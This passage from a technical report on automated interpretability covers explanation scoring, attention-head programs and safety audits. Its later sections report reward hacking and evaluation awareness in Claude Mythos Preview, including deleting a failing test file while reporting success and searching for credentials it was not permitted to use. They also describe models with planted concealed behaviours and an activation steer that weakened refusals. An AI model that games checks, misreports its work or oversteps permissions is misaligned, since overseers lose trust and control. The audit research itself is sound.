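| Embedding similarity | The same comparison, using a text-similarity program |
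| Judge rating | How well the hypothesis describes the strongest examples |
| *p*-value | How easily chance could produce the difference in activation |
| Cohen's *d* | The size of that difference, in standard deviations |

The fuzzing metric, as the appendix defines it, can penalize precise hypotheses. The program highlights one or two random tokens in an activating text, and the hypothesis gains points when the language model labels them as the cause of the activation. Random tokens usually aren't the cause, so a precise hypothesis could lose points by leading the model to the correct answer.

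The original explanation of one Gemma 2 feature was about knowledge and understanding of technology. Prompts written from it activated the feature no more than the controls did, so Cohen's *d* was 0. The agent then noticed that the texts were in informal French, and its best revision had a *d* of 2.53. However, another revision with nearly the same wording had a *d* of −0.72, meaning its controls activated the feature more than its prompts did. With only 12 prompts on each side, the score evidently depends heavily on which prompts are used.

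To measure the overall gain, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared one-shot explanations with the revisions that followed them.

| Model writing the hypotheses | Features | One-shot ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently improves on one-shot explanation, but their comparison gave refinement more chances to win by luck. A search through a large library has the same flaw. Each one-shot explanation competed with four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Revisions won about that often with Gemini and Claude, and less often with GPT-4o mini. The same seven metrics were also used both to guide the revisions and to pick the winner. A fairer test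 would choose one final revision and compare it with the one-shot explanation on new prompts, where the revision would win 50% of the time if the two were equally good.

The French example shows that the loop can correct a serious mistake. For each feature, the loop makes 13 language model calls instead of one and costs 34 times as much, although that is still less than one cent with GPT-4o mini.

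### Optimising the score

An agent that receives a score can learn to improve the score instead of the explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent tools for writing examples that should not activate a feature, pairs of examples that differ in one detail, and edge cases meant to disprove its current hypothesis. They compared the agent with EleutherAI's one-shot pipeline and with human experts on 27 features from a Gemma 2 SAE. The agent averaged 81.6% across three scores, the one-shot pipeline 83.8% and the experts 67.6%.

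The agent often did not use its tools. In one run, it tried 45 rewordings of an explanation without running any more experiments, and gained 2%. It rarely tested a feature's effect on the output, because doing so did not raise its score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and the one-shot pipeline, as expected when selecting the best of many.

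The scoring may also have penalised careful explanations. One expert's explanation, that a feature responds to parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date", had a detection score of 59%, while the one-shot explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' explanations were better because they covered weak activations and edge cases. But the experts wrote them to meet the project's own criteria for a good explanation, so those criteria can't show whether the explanations or the scores were at fault.

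### Tests with known answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids that dispute with a benchmark of more than 2,000 artificial components, each a function with a known rule. Some do arithmetic or change strings of letters, some respond to a concept, and others map one thing to another. One, for example, returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. An agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the rule. The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

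For concepts and relations, an evaluator used the description to pick the function's real behaviour from three options, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives GPT-4's success rates.

| Type of function | Fixed examples only | Experiments only | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Relations | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Without examples, the agent tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Two of the ten fixed examples were relevant, which solved this problem. Experiments then gave no further benefit for concepts but helped with relations, some of which had exceptions like the South American one.

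The results also depended on how strict the test was. GPT-4's descriptions of string functions passed the three-option test 82% of the time, but the code it wrote to reproduce the functions was exactly right only 23% of the time. A description can be accurate enough for recognising a function's typical behaviour and still get the rule wrong.

Newer models still have trouble with the testing stage. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. The paper's agent observes each component, proposes a role for it and changes its activations to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent takes that into account when it writes another.

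The best model chose the correct role category out of five for 79% of the 163 components, while always choosing the most common category would have been correct for 44%. The best score for written descriptions was 0.59 out of 1. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted the observations. More of the failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that crashed, or hypotheses the agent never resolved. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but only 52% of its code ran without an error.

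### Agreement with published explanations

For ordinary networks, researchers often check an agent's explanations against those published by human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) did this with six published analyses of circuits, which are sets of heads and feed-forward blocks that each carry out a particular task. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, made about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations seemed competitive with the experts', but so did those of a one-shot version that received a fixed set of results.

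The published explanations were not always right. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 varied texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the published explanation.

Claude's explanations could also match the published ones because it remembered them. One of the tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for this task without any experiments, it listed individual heads by number, with their roles. During the analysis, however, it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. For other tasks, it could often guess plausible roles without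 experiments. The scoring made guessing easier because a judge model matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions, and one task had only two descriptions to choose from.

To test whether the agent was relying on memory or on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent was using the evidence at least in part. Its stable accuracy at lower noise levels could mean either that it relied on memory or that it could still detect the real pattern.

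They also propose a measure that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ · (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

- JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change.
- KQ means exchanging the weights that determine where each head attends.
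- OV means exchanging the weights that determine what each head writes.

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. For the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, the one-shot version's −0.08 and random groups −0.28.

This measure tests only whether heads belong together, so a well-chosen group would score just as well with a wrong description. Haklay and colleagues suggest using it to pick the most coherent of several runs. The chosen run would then need a new score on different prompts, for the same reason that the best of 500 properties does.

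## Generating candidates freely and scoring them as a library

A fixed library contains only what its writers thought of, while an explainer working on one component at a time has few chances to find a good description. To try to solve both problems, researchers can combine the two approaches. A language model writes a hypothesis for each component, and researchers then pool the hypotheses and score every component against the whole pool. If the explainer describes a pattern badly for one component and well for another, both can get the good description. A language model also wrote TextSpan's sentences, but mostly from a general request, whereas this procedure bases each hypothesis on a component's behaviour.

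In the notation from the start of the report, each hypothesis needs only one concept vector *c*, however many components there are. Computing these vectors takes the most compute, which grows with the number of hypotheses and texts, and the rest is arithmetic. But a language model judging 100,000 written explanations on 10,000 texts each would have to make a billion judgements. Hypotheses written as computer programs avoid this, because running a short program takes very little compute.

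### Programs that imitate attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses programs to describe the attention heads of GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. A head's attention pattern is a matrix in which each row adds up to 1 and shows how one token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it. The programs describe only where a head attends, unlike TextSpan's sentences.

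The explainers were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. For each head, the prompt lists pairs of tokens from several sentences with the attention weight between them, grouped into four bands by weight. The explainer then writes a Python function that takes any sentence and returns a predicted attention matrix. Ready-made helper functions split the sentence into tokens and match these to spaCy's words, so the program can use grammar. The prompt also suggests positional patterns, such as attention to the previous or first token, as well as syntactic patterns and mixtures. These hints probably produce more usable programs, but they may steer the explainer away from other patterns.

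The explainer revised each program once. Hayes and colleagues then pooled fewer than 1,000 programs and looked for the one that best predicted each head's attention on held-out text from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories.

Readers can check a program more precisely than a sentence. *ViewLLM* (Hayes, Andreas and Li), an earlier stage of the project, includes a sample program that links grammatically related words. Its code uses word numbers as token positions, so if the tokeniser splits a word in two, every later link falls on the wrong token. A reader could not detect this mistake from the phrase "attends to grammatically related words".

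### IoU on an attention matrix

Attention weights are fractions, so IoU compares them cell by cell. It adds up the smaller of the two weights in each cell and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

IoU(*A*, *Â*) = Σ min(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ) / Σ max(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ)

- *A* is the head's real attention, and *Â* is the program's prediction.
- *i* is the token that attends, and *j* is the token it attends to.

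Suppose a program puts 60% of each token's attention on the first token and 40% on the token itself. The table compares this program with an invented head on the sentence "Lily saw a dog". Each list gives the weights on the four words in order.

| Attending token | Head | Program | Sum of smaller weights | Sum of larger weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| saw | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
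| a | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| dog | 0.5, 0.4, 0, 0.1 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | | | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The IoU is 3.4/4.6, or 0.74, although the program misses the link from "dog" to its verb, the most interesting part of the pattern. Moving the last 0.4 from "dog" to "saw" would raise the IoU to 0.86.

Because every row adds up to 1 in both matrices, the score depends only on *o*, the share of attention that the program places correctly:

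IoU = *o* / (2 − *o*)

Here *o* is 3.4/4, or 85%. An IoU of 0.61 means the program places about 76% of the attention correctly, and 0.67 means about 80%.

### Most heads did better with another head's program

Hayes and colleagues compared each head's own program with the best one in the pool for two of the models.

| Model | Heads | Mean IoU, own program | Mean IoU, best in pool | Gain | Heads whose best program was not their own |
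|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 99.9% |

In these percentages, a head's own program won for six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama. If a pool held 1,000 interchangeable programs, chance alone would produce about 0.1 such wins in GPT-2 and 0.7 in TinyLlama. GPT-2's programs therefore had some special fit to their own heads, but TinyLlama's showed almost none. The size of the gain is more informative than the percentages, because a narrow loss to a near-duplicate still counts as a loss.

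The paper's averages are inconsistent, even after its October 2026 revision changed some of the original figures. The abstract gives an average above 75% across the three models. The main text gives 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama, and the appendix gives the lower figures in the table. If the three models are weighted equally, Llama would have to score above 82% to match the abstract using the main text's figures, or above 97% using the appendix's. Yet the appendix describes Llama's scores as generally moderate. The appendix figures are the right ones for measuring the gain from pooling, because both sides of the comparison come from the same analysis.

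Part of the gain comes from trying hundreds of candidates instead of one. The winner's score also includes some luck unless it is measured on text that wasn't used to choose the winner.

A fairer test would give both methods the same number of tries. For a few heads, the explainer could write as many programs as the pool contains, and researchers could compare the best of these with the best of the pool on fresh text. If the pool's best program still scored higher, that would be evidence that the pool benefits from ideas developed for other heads, not just from having more programs to choose from.

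### How far a one-line program gets

Attention heads often send most of their attention to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B put more than 30% of their attention there on average.

If a head sends 80% of its attention to the first token, a one-line program that always attends to that token has an IoU of 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, which equals TinyLlama's average with the whole pool. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) used 80% as its cut-off and found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B exceeded it, so the one-line program would match or beat TinyLlama's average on those heads.

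The sinks in GPT-2 small are weaker. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured an average share of 56.3% in layers 4 to 11, which implies an average IoU of at least 0.39 for the one-line program. The heads' own programs averaged 0.46 across the model, and the best in the pool averaged 0.61. The comparison is rough because the texts and layers differ, but the one-line program seems to account for much of both scores.

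Sinks may also explain why the average rises from GPT-2 to TinyLlama. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads above the 80% cut-off grew from 46% in the smallest model to 78% in the largest. If a bigger model has more such heads, its scores can rise even if the programs are no better. But *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that sinks grew with model size in only one of the model families it tested.

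For these heads, "attend to the first position" is often a correct description. When Ran-Milo and colleagues gave GPT-2's first token the position signal of the second, the average attention on the first token fell from 56.3% to 1.7%. When they blanked out the word instead, the average was 56.1%. The position therefore causes the pattern, as the one-line program implies.

The description is incomplete. In Llama-3.2-3B, a few similar programs fit most heads, but Hayes and colleagues note that these heads still differ substantially. Many attend mainly to the first token and occasionally do something else. IoU gives little weight to these exceptions, which may be the heads' main contribution. One remedy is a second score that leaves out attention to the first token. In the example about Lily and the dog, the first program's score would fall from 0.74 to 0.41, while the better program's would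 fall only from 0.86 to 0.71.

### Replacing heads with their programs

Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with programs in place of some heads' attention patterns, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. A program supplies only the attention pattern, so the model's own weights still determine what information the head moves.

Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by 16% on average across the three models. Performance on question-answering tests held up until 30% to 40% of the heads were replaced. The paper concludes that its method almost completely captures what those heads do.

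One control deleted the heads, and the other gave each replaced head a random program from a category other than the head's own. The table shows the accuracy when 25% of the heads have wrong-category programs, averaged over three runs, next to the rate expected from guessing.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 26.8% | 28.7% | 27.7% |
| PIQA | 50% | 56.3% | 48.0% | 48.3% |
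| SciQ | 25% | 38.5% | 25.5% | 32.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 31.0% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 37.0% | 36.2% | 36.8% |
| COPA | 50% | 52.7% | 55.3% | 52.3% |

With the wrong programs, Llama did little better than guessing on most of the tests, so the choice of program matters. The categories also failed a check for distinct average patterns. Some of the "wrong" programs may therefore have resembled the right ones, which would make this control too lenient.

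In another way, the control is too harsh. A head that attends to the first token writes almost nothing. A wrong program redirects it to ordinary words, so it adds information that the rest of the model doesn't normally receive from it. That could ruin the answers even if the head had no useful role.

Deletion is the better control for such heads because it also leaves them with no output. A program must outperform deletion to show that it captures something the model needs. For some models, question answering improved slightly when the researchers replaced only a few heads. They suggest that this may resemble pruning, which removes parts a model can do without.

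Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, switched off heads in 14 models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In Llama-3.2-3B, they could switch off the 8.3% of heads that attended most to the first token and stay within 1% of the original accuracy. With better measures for choosing heads, they could switch off about 12% on average across all the models. They chose different heads for each input, so the share that a model can spare on every input may be smaller.

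Inactive heads could therefore explain why the first replacements did so little damage, but they probably don't account for a full 25%. Strong attention to the first token is also an unreliable sign of inactivity, and used alone it would have identified less than 5% of heads on average. The size of a head's output was a better guide for most models.

Another control would use the one-line program for every head under test. If the model then performed as well as it does with the selected programs, their extra detail would have no measurable value.

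### What the pool inherits from the explainer

Pooling helps most when many components share a pattern that the explainer describes well only some of the time, because one good program is then enough for all of them. Pooling can't supply a pattern that the explainer missed every time, and if every explanation comes from the same kind of text, all of them can miss the same patterns.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head that mostly attends to the first token on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code. An explainer that received only stories might call it a first-token head, and tests on TinyStories would probably support that label. Programs written for a thousand other heads using the same stories would be unlikely to capture what this head does on code.

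Some heads also have several functions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the pieces of long words, links the two pieces of a year such as 1776, and attends from one line break to the previous one. Simple stories contain few years, so an explainer would probably miss the year function. Even an example containing a year might not reveal the exact rule. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Choosing one program per head is also limiting, because the chosen program may cover only the most common function. *ViewLLM* includes code that fits a weighted combination of programs, which could cover several functions.

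Another head in the same model responds to information that isn't visible in the words it attends to. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The text still determines the weight, so a program could predict it, but only by recognising the charity and imitating the earlier head. An explainer working from pairs of words has little reason to write such a program.

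The instructions can leave gaps too. Hayes and colleagues also tested BERT, whose tokens can attend to later words, and the programs fitted most of its heads badly. They suggest that BERT's training task requires more varied and abstract attention patterns. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that BERT puts heavy attention on a separator marker in most layers, so a lack of sinks doesn't explain the poor fit. The prompt for GPT-2 may be another reason, because it forbids attention to later tokens. A program that follows this rule can't make earlier words attend to a marker at the end of a sentence, so a pool made mostly of such programs would fit BERT badly.

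### When to stop adding candidates

Researchers can estimate the value of a larger pool from the scores they already have. Suppose the pool has *N* programs, ranked from best to worst for one head. In a random subset of *m* programs, the program ranked *k* is the best with probability

C(*N* − *k*, *m* − 1) / C(*N*, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Multiplying each program's score by this probability and adding the results gives the expected best score for a pool of size *m*.

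For four programs with scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected best score is 0.50 with one program chosen at random, 0.63 with two, 0.68 with three and 0.70 with all four. Averaging these curves of best score against number of programs over all heads shows how much the last hundred programs contributed. To keep lucky scores from inflating the curve, researchers should rank the programs on one set of texts and use their scores from another.

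These expected gains can never grow as the pool gets larger, even if every program is useless. A flattening curve therefore doesn't prove that the pool is complete, since the explainer may just keep writing similar programs. *ViewLLM* proposed a more targeted way to expand the pool, which is to repeatedly sample the heads that the current programs fit worst, write and test new programs for them, and add these to the pool.

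A useful test of when to stop generating programs would add two equal-sized batches for the worst-fitting heads, one from the original explainer and text and one from a different explainer and a different kind of text. If only the second batch raises scores on new examples, the original source has stopped producing useful programs, but the pool still has gaps. If neither batch raises scores, and people who examine a sample of the worst-fitting heads find no pattern missing from the pool, more programs of the same kind are unlikely to help.

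## Looking for safety-relevant features nobody listed

Researchers who examine a model for safety check for known dangers, such as deception, and also look for dangers that nobody has thought of. A fixed list suits the first task because researchers can run the same checks on every version of a model and say exactly what they tested. Dangers nobody has thought of aren't on the list, so someone has to notice an odd behaviour or feature, explain it freely, and then work out whether it is dangerous.

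### Checking for a known danger

Anthropic used a fixed list of concepts, chosen in advance, while training its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card (April 2026), the developer's report on its abilities and risks, describes the list. The concepts included deception, distress, reward hacking (earning reward in training without doing the task as intended) and evaluation awareness (representing a situation as a test). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for these concepts and used them to find matching SAE features.

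During training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts of the model's work and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if any feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A long list of features leads to many false alarms. With 100 unrelated features, for example, 63% of harmless transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. People then read the most worrying groups.

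A list can also provide negative evidence. In one episode, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but its search query was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying feature was active while the model wrote the query, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had found the answer by accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and the model submitted it without disclosing where it came from.

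Barez and colleagues recommend limiting such a negative result to the part of the model analyzed. A team could then report that it found no deception feature among the 1,000 features it tested, but not that the model has none.

Two detectors for the same danger can also disagree. To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic had a second model write free-text summaries of Mythos's internal state just before each reply, and a grader checked the summaries for signs of a test. After Anthropic removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of turns in its safety audits showed signs of evaluation awareness, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. In most of the flagged audit turns, Mythos's own text did not mention a test. A simpler detector, built from the average difference in activations between prompts that do and don't describe a test, agreed only weakly with the grader's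 verdicts.

### Searching without a list

Anthropic extended its list with features that people had noticed while reading individual transcripts. A more systematic search for unlisted features could follow these steps:

1. Choose texts or tasks that could trigger unexpected behaviour.
2. Rank the features by how differently they activate on two sets of texts, or by how much they affect the output.
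3. Explain the top features freely, before comparing them with any list of known dangers.
4. Change the features' activations and see whether the behaviour changes.
5. Turn each confirmed finding into a check for the next version of the model.

The two ways of ranking can give different results. A common estimate of a feature's effect is

effect ≈ (*a* − *a*₀) · ∂*y*/∂*a*

- *a* is the feature's activation on the text of interest, and *a*₀ is its activation on a comparison text.
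- *y* is a number that describes the output, such as the score of one token.
- ∂*y*/∂*a* is how fast *y* changes as the activation rises.

Suppose one feature's activation rises by 5 between the texts and each unit adds 0.01 to the output score, for an estimated effect of 0.05. Another feature's activation rises by only 0.5, but each unit adds 0.8, for an estimated effect of 0.4. The second feature has eight times the estimated effect, even though its activation changes only a tenth as much.

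In an audit of refusals published in May 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked features by difference. Their system has a loop that refines hypotheses and a program that searches for features. A user asked the program for a feature related to hazardous content and mentioned explosives. It compared a small set of safety-sensitive prompts with matched harmless ones and looked for features that separated the two. It favoured features that behaved consistently when the prompts changed over those that only responded to shared words.

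The system then pushed the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model, strongly in the direction opposite to the top feature. This weakened the model's refusal of a dangerous request, but the model still refused an unrelated illegal request and answered harmless ones normally. The feature therefore seems more likely to help the model recognise one kind of danger than to produce refusals in general.

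The published evidence is a demonstration on a few prompts, with no refusal rates. The checks varied the request but kept the same direction, so they don't show what an arbitrary direction would do at that strength. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also withheld the feature's number and the exact settings to prevent misuse, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

The audit found a previously unknown feature, but the user had already named explosives as the danger to look for. The program also needs prompts in labelled groups, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave searches without such labels to future work.

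Causal tests can produce unexpected findings even when every concept tested is familiar. Anthropic tested a prepared list of emotions, personality traits and SAE features on coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos had taken destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while strengthening frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic had not expected this.

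Another result shows why a causal test needs to both suppress and amplify a feature at several strengths. In one session, the model searched for login credentials that it had no permission to use. Suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped the search, and the model worked on the task by ordinary means. Strongly amplifying the same feature also stopped the search, because the model refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the unwanted action, while stronger amplification led mostly to refusals. A researcher who tested only one strong amplification could have concluded that the feature prevents such behaviour.

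### What changed while a model learned Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which behaviours changed as a language model was trained, without a particular danger in mind. They trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

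They ran transcripts of the games through Gemma 3 27B rather than Qwen itself, and tagged the text using an SAE with about 262,000 features. The method can therefore find patterns in what Qwen wrote, including its written reasoning, but not in internal states that left no trace in the text.

Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each feature's activation correlated with the training step across 900 transcripts. A language model explained the top features, rated how interesting they were and grouped similar features into "meta-features". For comparison, other language models summarised the games in stages and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

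Three Diplomacy experts then judged whether hypotheses from each source were helpful and easy to apply. In a second test, three language models had to identify which of two short excerpts came from early in training and which came from late, with and without a hypothesis. A hypothesis counted as useful if it significantly improved their accuracy.

| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: easy to apply | Useful to the judge models |
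|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Grouped SAE features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Language-model summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The experts rated the summaries highest, but the summaries did worst in the second test. This is probably partly because the excerpts are 250 tokens long, which is enough to show a player adopting the manner of Napoleon but not a secret plan that unfolds over a whole game. The results are also less clear-cut than they look from the percentages. None of the nine examples that Yan and colleagues print for single features and summaries reaches statistical significance. In a separate comparison of sampling methods, SAE features and summaries each improved the judges' accuracy by about 7 to 8 percentage points.

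A hypothesis that helps a language model may not help a person. Yan and colleagues gave the same kind of task to 32 volunteers, who provided 277 responses on 18 hypotheses, about 15 each. The hypothesis that the trained player divided the map into spheres of influence raised the volunteers' accuracy by 52 points. The hypothesis about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, although it had raised the judge models' accuracy by 34. Several of the excerpt pairs the volunteers saw contained no foreign language. The only summary hypothesis that helped the volunteers was the one about a growing focus on opposing Germany.

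The researchers also tested whether the behaviours improved play. They added ten hypotheses from grouped features to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model, and its average score rose by 14.2%. They report a *p*-value of 0.006, which fits 20 games in each condition, but they describe only ten. With ten games, the *p*-value would be slightly above 0.05. They added all ten hypotheses together, so the results don't show which ones helped.

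The search led to a behaviour that nobody had predicted. The training gave a small reward for each message sent, so it was no surprise that one SAE feature tracked duplicate messages. The researchers used this feature to find relevant transcripts, but only by reading them did they notice that the model had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A simple keyword search then confirmed the pattern, and the same search can serve as a fixed check in later training runs.

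SAE features also helped explain a second training run that had failed to improve. A feature for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game rose in the successful run and stayed flat in the failed one. The two runs diverged on this feature at step 6, three steps before their rewards did.

### Blind audits

Researchers can measure how well people find hidden behaviour by planting it in a model and asking others to look for it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. This shows that people can succeed in such an audit, but not how much internal features contributed compared with what the auditors learned in other ways.

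People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

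The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and most configurations gave it one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The table gives some of the results. In the first three rows with a tool, another model wrote a varied set of inputs automatically.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
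|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automatic behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAE features helped little on any type of model. On models trained from documents with the weaker training against confession, the five tools that used internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that interpretability results on models with planted behaviours depend strongly on the training method.

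In one case, internal features did give the agent its first clue. A model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent found this in only one of 16 runs by chatting. SAE features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. With activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the automatic prompting tools, which used no internal information.

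Planted behaviours also help researchers decide how much to trust a clean result. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 86.6% of hidden behaviours, as the best prompting tool did on the easiest models, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 1.5%. At 22.2%, the average success rate on the hardest models, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%. These rates apply to the kinds of behaviour researchers planted, so they are little evidence of how well an audit would find a different kind of danger.

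Prompting alone isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors with access only to a model's inputs and outputs could not identify sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

### Where a finding can get lost

A search can fail at the start if none of the text it uses triggers the behaviour. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* used activations from 50 general questions. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, who would rarely come up in general questions. No tool that used internal activations helped find this behaviour. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, some of the imagined users worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another.

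Rare triggers require far more data. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000, 50 random prompts have a 0.5% chance of including one that triggers it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 random prompts. Choosing prompts that resemble likely triggers reduces this number, but requires guessing what the danger might be.

The SAE may have no feature for the pattern. In one training episode, Mythos had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The free-text summaries of its internal state referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, although the model never wrote about grading. Anthropic found an SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and suspects that its SAE was too small to learn one. The summaries should be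 read with caution, because they can contain invented details and the task instructions had mentioned a reward. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of the grader affected what the model did.

Even if the right feature exists, its label may accurately describe a topic without suggesting that anything is wrong. Some of the *AuditBench* models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into the code. The SAE tool reported a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

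A reader who searches labels only for words such as "deception" or "weapon" would miss that feature. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception and decides that the model is safer. Features with harmless-sounding descriptions could still contribute, but the team never tests them. Searching with a fixed list reintroduces coverage bias, even though a language model wrote the descriptions freely.

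Automatic filters can do the same thing. Yan and colleagues discarded features that a language model rated below three out of five for interest. A similar filter in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's search kept at most 4% of the candidates. Such filters save a lot of reading, but they favour features whose importance is obvious from the label. Researchers can partly avoid this if they rank features by their effect on a behaviour before reading any labels, and examine a random sample of the discarded features.

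Reports from an earlier audit can also narrow a search. In *AuditBench*, agents that read such reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which agents without the reports almost never raised. The agents with reports identified some behaviours more often but missed others that ordinary chat would have revealed.

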